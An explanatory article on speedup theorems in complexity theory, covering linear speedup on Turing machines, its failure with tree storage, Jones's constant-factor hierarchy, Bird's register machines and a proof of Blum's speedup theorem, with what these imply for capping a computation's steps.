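# Speedup theorems and what a limit on computing steps guarantees

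## What are steps, programs and a step budget?

Speedup theorems are results in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or other resources a computation needs. They show that, under stated conditions, any program for a task can be replaced by a faster one. On some machines, the new program is faster by a constant factor, such as two or a thousand. Blum's speedup theorem, which the computer scientist Manuel Blum published in 1967, shows that some computable problems have no fastest program.

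A common way to restrain a computer is to stop it after a fixed number of steps, called a step budget or cap. Speedup theorems are relevant because, if a program always has a faster alternative, a cap on steps may not limit what programs can accomplish. Whether it does depends on what a step is, what "faster" means, and what kind of limit the cap is meant to impose.

### Functions and programs

A mathematical function pairs every input with one output. Sorting, for example, is a function that pairs the input 7, 2, 9, 4 with the output 2, 4, 7, 9, but the function doesn't specify how to get from one to the other. A program is a finite list of instructions that a fixed machine can run. It computes a function if it halts with the right output on every input, and a function is computable if at least one program computes it.

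Many programs compute the sorting function. One is insertion sort, which takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already in order, as card players often do with a bridge hand. At worst, the last of N items is compared with all N − 1 before it, the one before that with N − 2, and so on, for a total of N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. The average for randomly ordered lists is about N²/4, according to *Elementary Sorts*, a web page that accompanies the textbook *Algorithms*.

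Merge sort splits the list into halves, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the two by repeatedly comparing their front items and taking the smaller. Halving a list of N items down to single items takes about lg N rounds, where lg is the logarithm to base 2, and the merges in each round take at most N comparisons in total. The whole sort therefore takes at most N lg N comparisons. Sedgewick and Wayne, in *Mergesort*, estimate the running times on a laptop that makes 100 million comparisons a second. Sorting a million items takes 2.8 hours by insertion sort and one second by merge sort. Sorting a billion takes 317 years by insertion sort and 18 minutes by merge sort. A supercomputer ten thousand times as fast as the laptop would still need a week to sort the billion items by insertion sort.

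The same difference appears when the budget is fixed and the task grows. With one million comparisons, insertion sort is guaranteed to sort any list of up to 1,414 items, while merge sort is guaranteed to sort any list of up to about 62,700.

Complexity is a property of a program, and only indirectly of the function that the program computes. *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* (Hartmanis and Hopcroft, 1971) assigns complexity to programs because every computable function has infinitely many programs, and some functions have no best program. We therefore can't always define a function's complexity as that of its best program.

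### Turing machines and steps

Comparisons are a natural unit for sorting, but the usual unit for computation in general is one step of a Turing machine, the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, chose a version with several tapes because it resembles a real computer more closely than Turing's single-tape machine does. Its control unit is always in one of finitely many states. Each tape is an endless row of squares, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet, and has a head that rests on one square.

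The machine's current state and the symbols under its heads fully determine its next step. In one step, it writes a symbol on each tape that it may write to, moves each head at most one square left or right, and enters a new state. *Course Welcome, Turing Machines, Decidability* (Bun, 2023) describes a setup in which the input starts on one tape, the other tapes start blank, and the machine stops when it reaches a special halting state, with its answer on an output tape. The numbers of tapes, symbols and states do not depend on the length of the input.

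Suppose a machine must check whether a string of n letters reads the same in both directions. With two tapes, it can copy the string to the second tape, return the first head to the start, and compare letters as the two heads move in opposite directions. That takes about 3n steps. With one tape, the obvious method is to remember the first letter, walk to the far end, compare, erase both letters, walk back and repeat, which takes about n²/2 steps. Hartmanis and Stearns proved that a one-tape machine can simulate a machine with several tapes in at most the square of the time, up to a constant factor, so the slowdown is never much worse than in this example.

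Real computers can also fetch the contents of any memory address without passing through the addresses in between. Theorists model this with the random-access machine, or RAM. The textbook chapter *Modeling running time* compares the RAM with a Turing machine that has one tape. The RAM can simulate T steps of the Turing machine in at most 10T steps, but the chapter's simulation of T RAM steps on the Turing machine may need as many as T⁴. Merge sort runs in N lg N time on a RAM but takes longer on the single tape.

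For many purposes, theorists ignore such differences because they are at most polynomial, meaning that a fixed power of T covers them. But they matter a good deal for a step budget, which has a definite meaning only once the machine is specified. A million steps do different amounts of work on different machines, and a larger alphabet lets a machine do more work in each step, which is how constant-factor speedup comes about.

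The rules of any Turing machine can be written as a finite string of bits, and a universal Turing machine can read that string and carry out the rules. A "program" can therefore be a text for one fixed universal machine. According to Bun, if the original machine halts in T steps, the universal one needs at most C · T log T steps, where C depends on the original machine but not on its input.

Some programs never halt, and no program can decide in every case whether a given program halts. Suppose a program H could decide, for every program p and input x, whether p halts on x. Then a program D could take the text of p and use H to check whether p halts when given its own text. D loops forever if p halts, and halts if p does not. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. This result, called the undecidability of the halting problem,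 limits what anyone can find out about running times.

### Running time and its exceptions

The running time of a program on an input is the number of steps the program takes before it halts. Longer inputs usually take longer, so theorists describe running time as a function of input length. *Computational Complexity* (Vadhan, 2013) defines t(n) as the largest number of steps the program takes on any input of length n. Because t(n) describes the worst case, a guarantee about it covers every input of that length.

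Theorists mostly compare growth. A function f is O(g) if f(n) is at most a fixed multiple of g(n) for every length n beyond some point. For example, 17n² + 33 is O(n²), but 2ⁿ is not O(g) for any polynomial g. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

It makes sense to look at growth rather than single inputs because anyone who knows the answers to finitely many questions can store them in the program as a lookup table. Vadhan states that for every decidable yes-or-no problem and every k, some program answers all inputs of length n up to k in n steps, just long enough to read them. The table makes the program longer. A table for all bit strings of up to 100 bits would need about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries, though the program containing it would still be finite.

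Comparisons between programs therefore usually include the phrase "for almost all inputs", which here means all but finitely many inputs. No lookup table can overturn a lower bound of this form, because a table covers only finitely many inputs. The weaker phrase "infinitely often" means on infinitely many inputs. The claim that program A is faster than program B for almost all inputs is false exactly when, infinitely often, A is not faster than B.

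A sorting program can have a better worst case than another for almost all lengths without being faster on almost all inputs. From seven items on, merge sort's bound of N lg N is below insertion sort's worst case, so merge sort has the better worst case for almost all lengths. But on a list already in order, insertion sort needs only N − 1 comparisons, while plain merge sort still makes about half of N lg N. Each program is therefore faster than the other on infinitely many inputs, and neither is faster on almost all of them.

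"Almost all" is also weaker here than in everyday speech, because the finitely many exceptions can include every input short enough for anyone ever to write down.

### Blum's axioms

Steps on a Turing machine are one cost among many, and a theory tied to one machine would have to start again for the next. Blum's remedy was to require only two properties of a cost. Write cost(p, x) for the cost of running program p on input x. A complexity measure is any way of assigning costs that satisfies these axioms:

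1. cost(p, x) has a value exactly when p halts on x.
2. Some program decides, for every p, x and m, whether cost(p, x) = m.

Time satisfies both axioms. The number of steps p takes on x before halting is defined exactly when p halts on x. To decide whether that number equals m, one runs p on x for m steps and checks whether it halts at the last one. The second axiom requires only a way to check a proposed value, not a way to predict the number of steps in advance, which the halting problem would make impossible.

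Checking the axioms for memory takes slightly more work. The cost is the number of squares that the head of a one-tape machine visits, and it is undefined when the machine never halts, so the first axiom holds by definition. The second requires a way to decide whether the cost is exactly m. St. Francis Xavier University's *Turing Machines* (2026) describes a machine's configuration as its state, its tape contents and the position of its head. A machine with q states and s symbols that stays within m squares has at most q · m · sᵐ configurations. With five states, two symbols and ten squares, that makes 51,200. Since each configuration determines the next, a machine that returns to an earlier one will repeat itself forever. After q · m · sᵐ steps, the machine has therefore halted, visited more than m squares or begun to repeat itself, and we can tell whether it halted after visiting exactly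 m.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft also give examples of counts that violate the axioms. Assigning zero to every run violates the first axiom, because programs that never halt would also get a count. Program length violates it for the same reason. Assigning zero when the program halts and no value otherwise satisfies the first axiom but violates the second, because a program that could decide whether the count is zero would solve the halting problem.

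The axioms keep out such degenerate counts, but they do not single out realistic ones. Squaring every step count, for example, yields another legitimate measure. What makes so loose a definition useful is a theorem, which Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove, that any two measures on the same list of programs bound each other. Treat inputs as the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. For any two measures, cost₁ and cost₂, there is a computable function r such that, for every program p,

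cost₂(p, x) ≤ r(x, cost₁(p, x)) for almost all x,

and the same holds with the two measures exchanged.

Time and memory on a one-tape machine illustrate the pattern. A run of t steps visits at most t + 1 squares. A run that halts after visiting m squares never repeats a configuration, so it lasts at most q · m · sᵐ steps, where q is the program's number of states and s its number of tape symbols. For any input x at least as large as both q and s, this is at most x · m · xᵐ, so the same function works for every program on all but finitely many inputs. The function is enormous, and Hartmanis and Hopcroft warn that a computable relation between measures may therefore mean little in practice. The relation is useful in proofs, where it can extend a result about one measure to all the others.

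### What a cap might bound

A step budget of T is the largest number of steps a program may take before it must stop. T may be a fixed number, such as a million, or a function T(n) that allows more steps for longer inputs. Either kind can be enforced as long as T is computable, by running the program for T steps and then stopping it. This works even though no general method can determine whether a program will ever halt.

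The cap therefore clearly binds the program. The claim that it also bounds capability is less clear, because people can mean different things by it. One meaning is that there is a best result that any possible program for the machine could achieve within T steps, counting even the programs that nobody will ever find.

The cap could also mean that the best program known today sets the limit. Someone who knew only insertion sort would then conclude that the longest list that can be sorted with a million comparisons has 1,414 items.

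The claim can also mean that someone can compute the limit, or can prove that no program will exceed a stated figure. This is stronger than the claim that a limit exists, and a person who relied on the cap as a safeguard would want the stronger claim to hold. The answer differs between the three readings, so an argument that establishes one does not automatically establish the others.

Hartmanis and Stearns gave an early example of a question about step limits that always has a yes-or-no answer but that no procedure can settle in every case. They considered machines that print endless sequences of binary digits, and asked whether some machine can print a given sequence's first n digits within T(n) steps for every n. No procedure can take an arbitrary program that prints a sequence and decide whether any program prints the same sequence within that bound.

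The proof starts from a computable sequence b that no machine can print within the time bound. Given any Turing machine M, it constructs a program that prints a zero for each step M takes and, if M halts, continues with the digits of b from that place on. If M never halts, the output is all zeros, which a machine can print within the bound. If M halts, the output differs from b in only finitely many places. No machine can then print it within the bound, because that machine could be modified to store the missing digits of b and print b within the bound too. Deciding whether the program's output can be printed within the bound would therefore decide whether M halts.

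## Can any program be made faster by a constant factor?

On a Turing machine with at least two tapes, the answer is yes, apart from the time the machine needs to read its input. This is the linear speedup theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. In its usual modern form, the theorem covers any machine with two or more tapes that solves a problem in f(n) steps on inputs of length n. For every number c > 0, another machine with the same number of tapes solves the same problem in at most

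f(n)/c + 2n + 3

steps. The faster machine uses the same method as the original, but with a larger alphabet.

### The proof

The faster machine N has an alphabet containing all the symbols of the original machine M and one new symbol for every possible block of m old ones, where m is a whole number we choose. If m is 3, for example, a single new symbol stands for the block "abb".

N first packs the input. It reads the first tape, blanking it as it goes, collects m symbols at a time in its control unit, and writes each block as one symbol on the second tape. It then returns to the start of the packed text. This takes at most 2n + 3 steps. From then on, N uses its second tape to simulate M's input tape and its first tape to simulate M's second tape.

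N now simulates M in rounds of m steps. In m steps, a head of M moves at most m squares, so it stays within the block where it started and the two blocks beside it. N needs six steps for each round, and all its heads work at the same time:

1. In four steps, each head moves one square left, back, one square right and back again. N's control unit then holds the three blocks around each head. It also keeps track of M's state and of where each of M's heads stands within its block.
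2. This information fully determines M's next m steps. N's rules list the outcome for every possible combination, so N can go straight to the result.
3. In the last two steps, each head rewrites the middle block, moves to a neighbouring block and rewrites that. Two steps are enough because M cannot change both neighbours in one round. To do so, its head would have to cross the whole middle block, which takes more than m moves.

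So N simulates m steps of M in six steps, and f(n) steps in about 6f(n)/m. If m is 6c, that is f(n)/c steps. A slightly larger m compensates for the last round, which may be incomplete.

### A worked example

Suppose M takes n² steps and we want a machine ten times as fast. On an input of 1,000 symbols, M takes a million steps. With m = 60, N takes 16,667 rounds, or 100,002 steps, plus at most 2,003 steps for the repacking, for a total of about 102,000.

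If M uses three symbols (0, 1 and blank), N needs 3⁶⁰ packed symbols, or about 4 × 10²⁸. Its control unit grows even more, because with two tapes it needs a rule for each of up to 3³⁶⁰ combinations of blocks, or about 6 × 10¹⁷¹. A packed symbol carries about 95 bits of information, compared with about 1.6 for one of M's symbols, so N takes fewer steps by doing more work in each one.

Hartmanis and Stearns's own construction is more economical. It packs symbols in pairs and keeps two more old symbols per tape in the control unit, so the new machine always has access to the symbol under each of M's heads and the symbols next to it. One new step can therefore replace two old ones. Repeating the construction four times gives a machine sixteen times as fast, with 3¹⁶ symbols, or about 43 million. But each halving of the running time squares the size of the alphabet, so the alphabet still grows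 exponentially with the speedup.

The compressed tape holds fewer symbols but just as much information, so Regan, in *Linear Speed-Up, Information Vicinity, and Finite-State Machines*, calls the compression "really an illusion".

### Reading the input

The term 2n + 3 does not shrink as c grows. For the n² program with c = 10, an input of ten symbols takes 100 steps on M and up to 33 on N, so N is only about three times as fast. The speedup approaches a factor of ten as the input gets longer.

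For a program whose running time is proportional to n, reading the input takes up a large part of the running time at every length. Regan notes that Hartmanis and Stearns's method can reduce such a program's running time to (1 + ε)n steps for any ε > 0. A machine must read all n letters before it can accept a palindrome. The two-tape palindrome check described earlier takes about 3n steps, so no choice of alphabet can make it more than about three times as fast.

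Some problems can be solved, but not in exactly n steps, where n is the length of the input. A machine works in real time if it reads one symbol per step and, at each step, gives the answer for the input so far. Hartmanis and Stearns described a set of words that no multitape Turing machine can recognise in real time. The set contains every sequence of strings of 0s and 1s, divided by separators, in which the last string read backwards matches an earlier one.

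Suppose the earlier strings have six digits each. There are 64 such strings, so the machine may have read any of 2⁶⁴ collections of them, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. It must be able to distinguish these collections in the seven steps it takes to read another separator and six more digits. In that time, each head can reach only seven squares on either side. A machine with two tapes, three symbols and 1,000 states can therefore distinguish at most 1,000 × 3³⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, which is too few.

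A larger alphabet raises this number, but the machine still fails once the strings are long enough. The number of collections grows doubly exponentially with string length, while the number of cases the machine can distinguish grows only exponentially. Even a machine with the alphabet and control unit of N in the example would fail once the strings had 13 digits.

### Machines with one tape

A single-tape machine has no second tape for the packed input, so it must carry each block past the part of the input it has not yet packed. This takes about n/m trips of up to n squares each. The speedup theorem still holds for single-tape machines that take at least n² steps, because a large m makes the total for these trips, at most about n²/m steps, small in comparison. It fails for some shorter running times.

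The limit is much stricter for running times proportional to n. *Weight-Reducing Turing Machines* recalls that one-tape machines this fast are no more powerful than finite automata, which read the input once and have no tape to write on. A finite automaton cannot check palindromes of every length, because it would have to remember the first half of the input, however long. So a one-tape machine cannot check palindromes in a number of steps proportional to n, no matter how large its alphabet is.

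A speedup does not always require a larger alphabet. *Speed-up theorem without tape compression* (1990) deals with nondeterministic single-tape machines, whose rules may allow several next steps and which accept an input if at least one series of choices leads to acceptance. If such a machine takes T(n) ≥ n² steps, then for every k there is an equivalent machine that is k times as fast and writes only zeros and ones. Because the alphabet is fixed at two symbols, the extra complexity has to go into the control unit.

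### Storage shaped like a tree

The proof of the speedup theorem relies on the fact that a head can reach only a small part of a tape in a few steps. With other kinds of storage, a machine can reach far more in the same number of steps. *Are Parallel Machines Always Faster Than Sequential Machines?* (Mak, 1993) describes a Turing machine whose tapes are infinite binary trees. Each cell has two cells below it, and in one step the head can move to either of these or to the cell above.

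In 1993, Martin Hühne proved that linear speedup fails on machines with tree storage if the faster machine must simulate the original on-line, keeping pace with it as instructions arrive. Regan adapted the argument to a machine whose running time includes extra steps for reaching a distant memory cell. If reaching cell number a counts as log₂ a steps, access takes about as long as in a tree, where cell a lies about log₂ a levels down.

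The argument starts with a program that stores n bits and then fetches them one at a time on request. Each request takes time about log₂ n. We choose the bits so that a large part of them has no description much shorter than itself. Another machine with a larger alphabet may rearrange the bits in any way, but each of its cells can hold only C bits. If it could answer every request from its first few cells, the contents of those cells would be a short description of the stored bits, which is impossible. Some request must therefore make it go at least as far as cell n/(4C + 1), which takes time at least log₂ n − log₂(4C + 1). Always making the slowest request forces the machine to take at least this long each time.

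The larger alphabet therefore saves a fixed amount of time per request rather than a fixed fraction. With packed symbols of about 95 bits, the saving is at most about 8.6. A saving of 8.6 would reduce the time per request from 19.9 to 11.3 when the machine stores a million bits, but only from 39.9 to 31.3 when it stores a trillion. As n grows, the ratio of the two times approaches 1.

Regan's explanation uses what Feldman and Shapiro called the vicinity of a machine, which is roughly the amount of data that can affect its next t steps. With k ordinary tapes, the heads can reach k(2t + 1) cells in t steps. With half as many steps, they reach about half as many cells, and the machine can make up for this if each cell holds twice as much. In a tree, a head can reach on the order of 2ᵗ cells. With half the steps, it reaches about a thousand cells instead of a million when t is 20, and about a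 million instead of a trillion when t is 40. This ratio keeps growing with t, so no fixed alphabet can store enough in each cell to make up for it.

Regan therefore contends that linear speedup is possible only if the vicinity grows no faster than some fixed power of t. His reasoning covers only on-line simulations and assumes that the faster machine needs all the data the slower one could reach, and he does not present the claim as a general theorem. Random-access machines also have exponential vicinity, so the thesis suggests that they lack linear speedup too. Feldman and Shapiro argued that under known physics a realistic machine has at most cubic vicinity, which would make both trees and random-access machines idealisations.

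### A language in which constants matter

If programmers cannot change the machine, they cannot enlarge its alphabet. Jones (1993), in *Constant time factors do matter*, studied this situation with a small programming language. Jones (1997), in *Computability and Complexity*, gives the proof for a language called I. Each I program has a single variable, whose value is a binary tree built from one basic symbol. The commands take trees apart, join them, assign values and repeat other commands.

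Jones proved that there is a constant b such that, for every a ≥ 1, some yes-or-no problem can be solved in a · b · n steps but not in a · n steps, where n is the size of the input. Multiplying the step limit by b therefore increases the set of problems that can be solved within it.

The proof resembles the earlier one for the halting problem. A program called diag takes the text of a program p, of size n, and does three things:

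1. It computes the limit a · n.
2. It runs p on p's own text for at most that many steps.
3. It answers "no" if p has answered "yes", and "yes" if p has answered "no" or has run out of time.

Suppose some program p always gave the same answers as diag and never took more than a · n steps. When diag receives the text of p, p finishes within the limit and diag gives the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption that their answers always match. So no program can do what diag does within a · n steps.

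We still have to show that diag itself is fast enough. In I, simulating one step of p takes at most a fixed number of steps, the same for every p. Computing the limit also takes at most a fixed multiple of a · n steps. With the small number of steps for the final test, the total is at most a · b · n, where b depends on neither a nor p.

The proof fails at this point for Turing machines because a universal machine has a fixed alphabet and must encode each packed symbol of a sped-up machine over many squares. The faster the sped-up machine is, the longer each of its steps takes to simulate. Regan notes in *Machine Models and Linear Time Complexity* (1993) that Jones's result is sharp because his simulation overhead is the same for every program, and that Sudborough and Zalcberg had found similar results for random-access machines in 1976.

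Jones's book gives b as 249. Ben-Amram and Jones (1999) worked out the details in *A Precise Version of a Time Hierarchy Theorem* and lowered the factor to 232. The book leaves open whether any factor above 1 would be enough. Jones's theorem is a finer-grained result related to the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that programs can always solve more problems if their time limit is raised enough.

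### Speedup without new hardware

Linear speedup is sometimes possible even when the machine is fixed. In *Computational Complexity on Register Machines*, Bird (1973) considered speedup on Turing machines trivial because it replaces the hardware, and asked whether a faster program could run on the same machine. His machine has registers that hold whole numbers of any size. It can copy a register, add or subtract 1, set a register to zero, and test whether a number is zero or negative. Bird proved that every program for this machine has an equivalent one that takes half as many steps. Repeating the construction gives a speedup by any constant factor.

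The faster program saves steps by postponing assignments. Its text contains a separate section for each possible list of pending assignments, so the program's current position in the text records which ones are pending. Bird showed that if the original program uses k registers, any list of 3k assignments has the same effect as some list at most half as long, because many assignments overwrite or cancel earlier ones.

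The shorter list may require adding numbers larger than 1, which the machine cannot do in one step. The new program therefore stores each register's value divided by 3k and again tracks the remainder by its position in the program text. Adding a number of up to 3k then changes the stored value by at most 1. A further change removes unnecessary tests. This construction enlarges the program text instead of the alphabet.

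Bird's example is a program that squares a number x in 2x² + 4x steps. The faster version takes x² + 2x − 1 steps for x ≥ 2, so for x = 100 the count falls from 20,400 to 10,199. The faster version has sixteen instructions, while the original has eight. But Bird does not count the instructions that read the input or write the output, and both programs write their answer by adding 1 to an output register x² times.

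The result also depends on a weak set of instructions. Bird proved that a machine loses this speedup property if it can add and subtract the contents of two registers, or if an instruction can use the number in one register to choose another register, as on a random-access machine. Both proofs require the faster version of an on-line program to be on-line too, and Bird did not know whether this condition could be dropped. He also showed that no set of instructions allows every program to be sped up by more than a constant factor. The larger speedups in Blum's theorem apply to specially constructed functions.

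### What this means for a cap on steps

Suppose a cap allows n² steps on a two-tape Turing machine but does not limit the size of its alphabet. By the speedup theorem with c = 2,000, any task that such a machine can do in 1,000n² steps can also be done within the cap for every n ≥ 6. If the original machine has three symbols, the construction needs about 3¹²⁰⁰⁰ symbols. The cap permits the resulting machine, even though nobody could build it.

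A cap on steps therefore limits work only if it also fixes the alphabet. A two-tape machine with three symbols can write at most about 3.2 million bits in a million steps. With the packed alphabet from the earlier example, it can write 190 million. A larger control unit can also save steps, so fixing the alphabet is not enough. One solution is to state the cap for a single universal machine and count only programs written for it.

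The number of tapes also affects how long an input a program can handle within a step limit. With a million steps, the two-tape palindrome check can handle about 333,000 letters, and the obvious one-tape method about 1,400. A better one-tape program cannot always match the two-tape one, because Hennie and Stearns note in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* that moving from two tapes to one sometimes requires squaring the number of steps.

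Mak proved that an alternating machine with tree storage, which can split into branches that run in parallel, can simulate T steps of an ordinary tree machine in time proportional to T/log T + n. An alternating machine's step count measures the length of its branches, not their combined work.

Even on a fixed machine, the available instructions determine whether a larger step limit makes more problems solvable. On Bird's basic register machine, doubling the limit makes no new function computable, because every program has an equivalent that takes half the steps. In Jones's language, multiplying the limit by 232 does make new problems solvable. Bird's registers hold numbers of any size, so a single step can copy a number with a million digits. A step limit on his machine therefore doesn't limit the amount of data moved.

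## Which problems have no fastest program?

Constant-factor speedup depends on a machine's alphabet, storage and instructions. Blum's speedup theorem holds on every machine that can compute all the computable functions, even if the machine stays fixed. The improvement from one program to the next is also much larger, and can be exponential or as large as any computable function we choose in advance.

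### The theorem

Take any computable function r, such as r(y) = 2ʸ. Blum proved that there is a computable yes-or-no function f with the following property. For every program p that computes f, there is another program q that also computes f, and

r(cost(q, x)) < cost(p, x) for almost all x.

A function with this property has r-speedup. The cost can be time, memory or any other complexity measure.

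With r(y) = 2ʸ, if p takes a million steps on a large enough input, q takes at most 19, because 2²⁰ is more than a million. In *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem*, Weisstein writes that in this case we can always reduce a running time of T(x) to O(ln T(x)), so f has no program that is even nearly optimal. Since q is also a program for f, another program is faster than q in the same way, and Hartmanis and Hopcroft note that we can repeat the logarithmic speedup as often as we like.

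This would be impossible if each improvement had to hold for every x instead of "for almost all x". Step counts are whole numbers, so they cannot keep falling on the same input. Three exponential improvements reduce a million steps to at most 19, then 4, then 1, and a fourth is impossible. In an endless series of improvements, the input from which each one holds must therefore grow without limit.

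### The order of the choices

In the theorem, we choose r first, and f may depend on r. We then choose p, and q may depend on p. The finitely many exceptions may depend on both p and q. A single q that beat every p would have to beat itself, which is impossible if r(y) is at least y.

We cannot choose f before r either, because no computable function has r-speedup for every r. Calude, Istrate and Zimand (1992) prove this in *Recursive Baire Classification and Speedable Functions* by letting r depend on the input x as well as on the rival's cost y. Let p be any program for f, and set r(x, y) = cost(p, x) + 1, which is computable because p halts on every input. A rival would need cost(p, x) + 1 < cost(p, x), which is false for every x.

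The argument also works for an r that depends only on y, if every program's cost on input x is at least x. Van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, makes this assumption throughout. Let r(y) be one more than the largest cost of p on any input up to y. If q has cost y on input x, then x is at most y, so r(y) is greater than cost(p, x).

A function with a large speedup must therefore take very many steps to compute. Van Emde Boas remarks that a computable yes-or-no problem can have r-speedup only if r is small compared with the problem's complexity. Smaller speedups can occur in functions that take far fewer steps. He reports a theorem by Schnorr and Stumpf about yes-or-no functions that may be undefined on some inputs. Some of these functions have programs whose running time is only slightly greater than the length of the input, and even then other programs are faster by more than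 any constant factor.

### A function that contradicts cheap programs

Blum's own proof is difficult. Hartmanis and Hopcroft found a more direct one that starts with memory, measured as the number of tape cells a one-tape Turing machine uses. They number all such machines so that program i has at most i tape symbols. They also modify the machines so that none can run forever within a fixed stretch of tape. We can then always find out whether a program halts within a given memory limit.

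We can assume that r is increasing, that r(y) is at least 2ʸ, and that a machine can mark off r(y) cells without using any more cells. If r does not meet these conditions, we can replace it with a larger function that does, because speedup by the larger function implies speedup by the smaller one.

The proof uses a sequence of memory limits:

h(1) = 1 and h(n) = r(h(n − 1)) + 1.

For r(y) = 2ʸ, the first four limits are 1, 3, 9 and 513. The fifth is 2⁵¹³ + 1, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁵⁴.

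We now define f for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, crossing programs off the list as we go. On input n:

1. Look at the programs from 1 to n − 1 that we have not yet cancelled, and find the smallest i such that program i uses fewer than h(n − i) cells on input n.
2. If there is one, let f(n) be "no" if program i answers "yes", and "yes" otherwise. Then cancel program i permanently.
3. If there is none, let f(n) be "no".

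The function f is computable because we can go through the inputs in order up to n, and each check uses a limited amount of memory. In their version of this step, Hartmanis and Hopcroft add 1 to the program's output. Reversing a yes-or-no answer, as they do in another proof, works equally well because the result also differs from the program's output.

For r(y) = 2ʸ, the limits in cells for the first four programs are as follows.

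| Input | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 | – |
| 5 | 513 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.7 × 10¹⁵⁴ | 513 | 9 | 3 |

Suppose we have cancelled nothing before input 5. On that input, program 1 uses 600 cells, program 2 uses 8 and program 3 uses 2. Program 1 is over its limit of 513, while programs 2 and 3 are under theirs. We choose program 2 because it has the lower program number. If it answers "yes", we set f(5) to "no" and cancel program 2.

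On input 6, program 1 uses 700 cells, which is now far below its limit, so we choose an output that differs from program 1's and cancel program 1. If program 3 still uses only a few cells on input 7, we cancel it on that input in the same way.

A program with a higher number has a lower limit on the same input. It can therefore use less memory than earlier programs without being contradicted, so faster programs can appear further down the list.

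### Every program for f needs a lot of memory

If program i computes f, then we never cancel it, because cancelling it on some input would make f differ from the program's output on that input.

Only i − 1 programs have smaller numbers, and we cancel each at most once, so beyond some input we cancel none of them. Suppose program i used fewer than h(n − i) cells on an input n beyond that point. No uncancelled program with a smaller number could be under its limit on n, because we would then cancel one of them. Program i would therefore be the smallest candidate, and we would cancel it, which is a contradiction.

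So program i needs at least h(n − i) cells for almost all n.

### Each program has a much cheaper rival

The obvious program for f repeats the whole construction. Its largest simulation is of program 1, which may use almost h(n − 1) cells before reaching its limit. Leaving out the lowest-numbered programs would save memory.

For any number k, we cancel each of the programs from 1 to k at most once, so there is some input v from which we cancel none of them. From then on, simulating them has no effect on f. A faster program can store the values of f for all inputs before v, together with a list of the programs cancelled by then. On later inputs, it starts from this list and simulates only programs with numbers above k.

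Floyd's unpublished draft *The speedup theorem* (1984) describes a similar saving for a yes-or-no function. Each of his programs stores two numbers, w and v, and does not try to cancel programs numbered below w on inputs from v onwards. For each w, the program computes exactly the original function if v is large enough. The proof shows that such a v exists but gives no way to find it.

The better program can run its simulations one after another on the same stretch of tape, so the largest simulation determines how much memory it needs. Because program i has at most i symbols, each of its cells takes up at most i cells in the simulation. Simulating program i therefore takes at most i · h(n − i) cells.

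For example, if r(y) = 2ʸ, k = 3 and n = 8, simulating program 4 takes at most 4 × 513 = 2,052 cells, and simulating program 7 takes at most seven. The target, h(n − k), is h(5), or about 2.7 × 10¹⁵⁴ cells, which is more than enough for the simulations and the list of cancelled programs. As n grows, the list grows only in proportion to n, while h grows exponentially at each step. So for every k, some program for f needs at most h(n − k) cells for almost all n.

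To find a rival for program i, we set k = i + 1. The rival q then satisfies, for almost all n,

r(cells used by q) ≤ r(h(n − i − 1)) < h(n − i) ≤ cells used by program i.

This proves the theorem for memory. If n − i is 5 and both bounds hold, program i needs at least 2.7 × 10¹⁵⁴ cells, while q needs at most 513. The bounds may begin to hold only for much larger n, where both numbers are far larger.

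### What takes the place of a best program

The function f has no single best cost, but the sequence h(n − 1), h(n − 2), h(n − 3) and so on describes its complexity completely. For each member of the sequence, some program for f costs at most that much on almost all inputs. Conversely, every program for f costs at least as much as some member. Van Emde Boas calls such a sequence a complexity sequence and explains that all the known proofs of Blum's theorem construct one.

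The sequence also shows that endless speedup has a limit. Every program for f uses more than h(n/2) cells on almost all inputs, with n/2 rounded down, even though for each one there is another program that uses exponentially fewer cells. This is because program i uses at least h(n − i) cells for almost all n, and n − i is greater than n/2 once n is greater than 2i.

For every k, some program for f needs at most h(n − k) cells on almost all inputs. Some caps are too small, but there is no smallest cap in the sequence h(n − k) that is enough.

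### From memory to time

Time is harder to handle directly because the steps of successive simulations add up, while tape can be reused. We can instead derive the result for time from the result for memory, using the two earlier bounds for one-tape machines: a run of t steps visits at most t + 1 cells, and a halting run that visits m cells takes at most x · m · xᵐ steps for large enough x.

Every program for f uses more than x cells for almost all x, so we can replace x by m in the second bound, which gives at most 2^(m²) steps.

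To get r-speedup in time, we repeat the memory proof with the larger function r(2^(y²)) + 1 in place of r. For every program p, the proof gives a rival q such that, if q uses m cells, p uses more than r(2^(m²)) + 1 cells. The rival q takes at most 2^(m²) steps, while p takes more than r(2^(m²)) steps because it cannot visit that many cells in r(2^(m²)) steps or fewer. So r applied to q's running time is less than p's running time.

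Hartmanis and Hopcroft use the same idea for any complexity measure. Any two measures bound each other, so there is an increasing computable function R that converts a bound on memory into a bound on the other cost, and the reverse. They choose an f whose speedup in memory is R(r(R(y))). For every program p and its rival q, this gives

R(r(cost(q, x))) ≤ R(r(R(memory(q, x)))) < memory(p, x) ≤ R(cost(p, x)).

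Because R is increasing, r(cost(q, x)) is less than cost(p, x). The same reasoning applies to any realistic programming language that can express all computable functions and whose costs satisfy Blum's axioms.

### A slow computer against a fast one

Hartmanis and Hopcroft illustrate the theorem with two computers that can both compute every computable function. One has a rich instruction set and performs an enormous number of operations per second, while the other has only a few of those instructions and performs one operation every hundred years.

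The running times of the two computers, measured in seconds, are two complexity measures, so some computable function bounds the slow computer's time in terms of the fast one's. There is a function f whose speedup is larger than this bound. For every program p that computes f, another program q also computes f and, on almost all inputs, finishes sooner on the slow computer than p does on the fast one.

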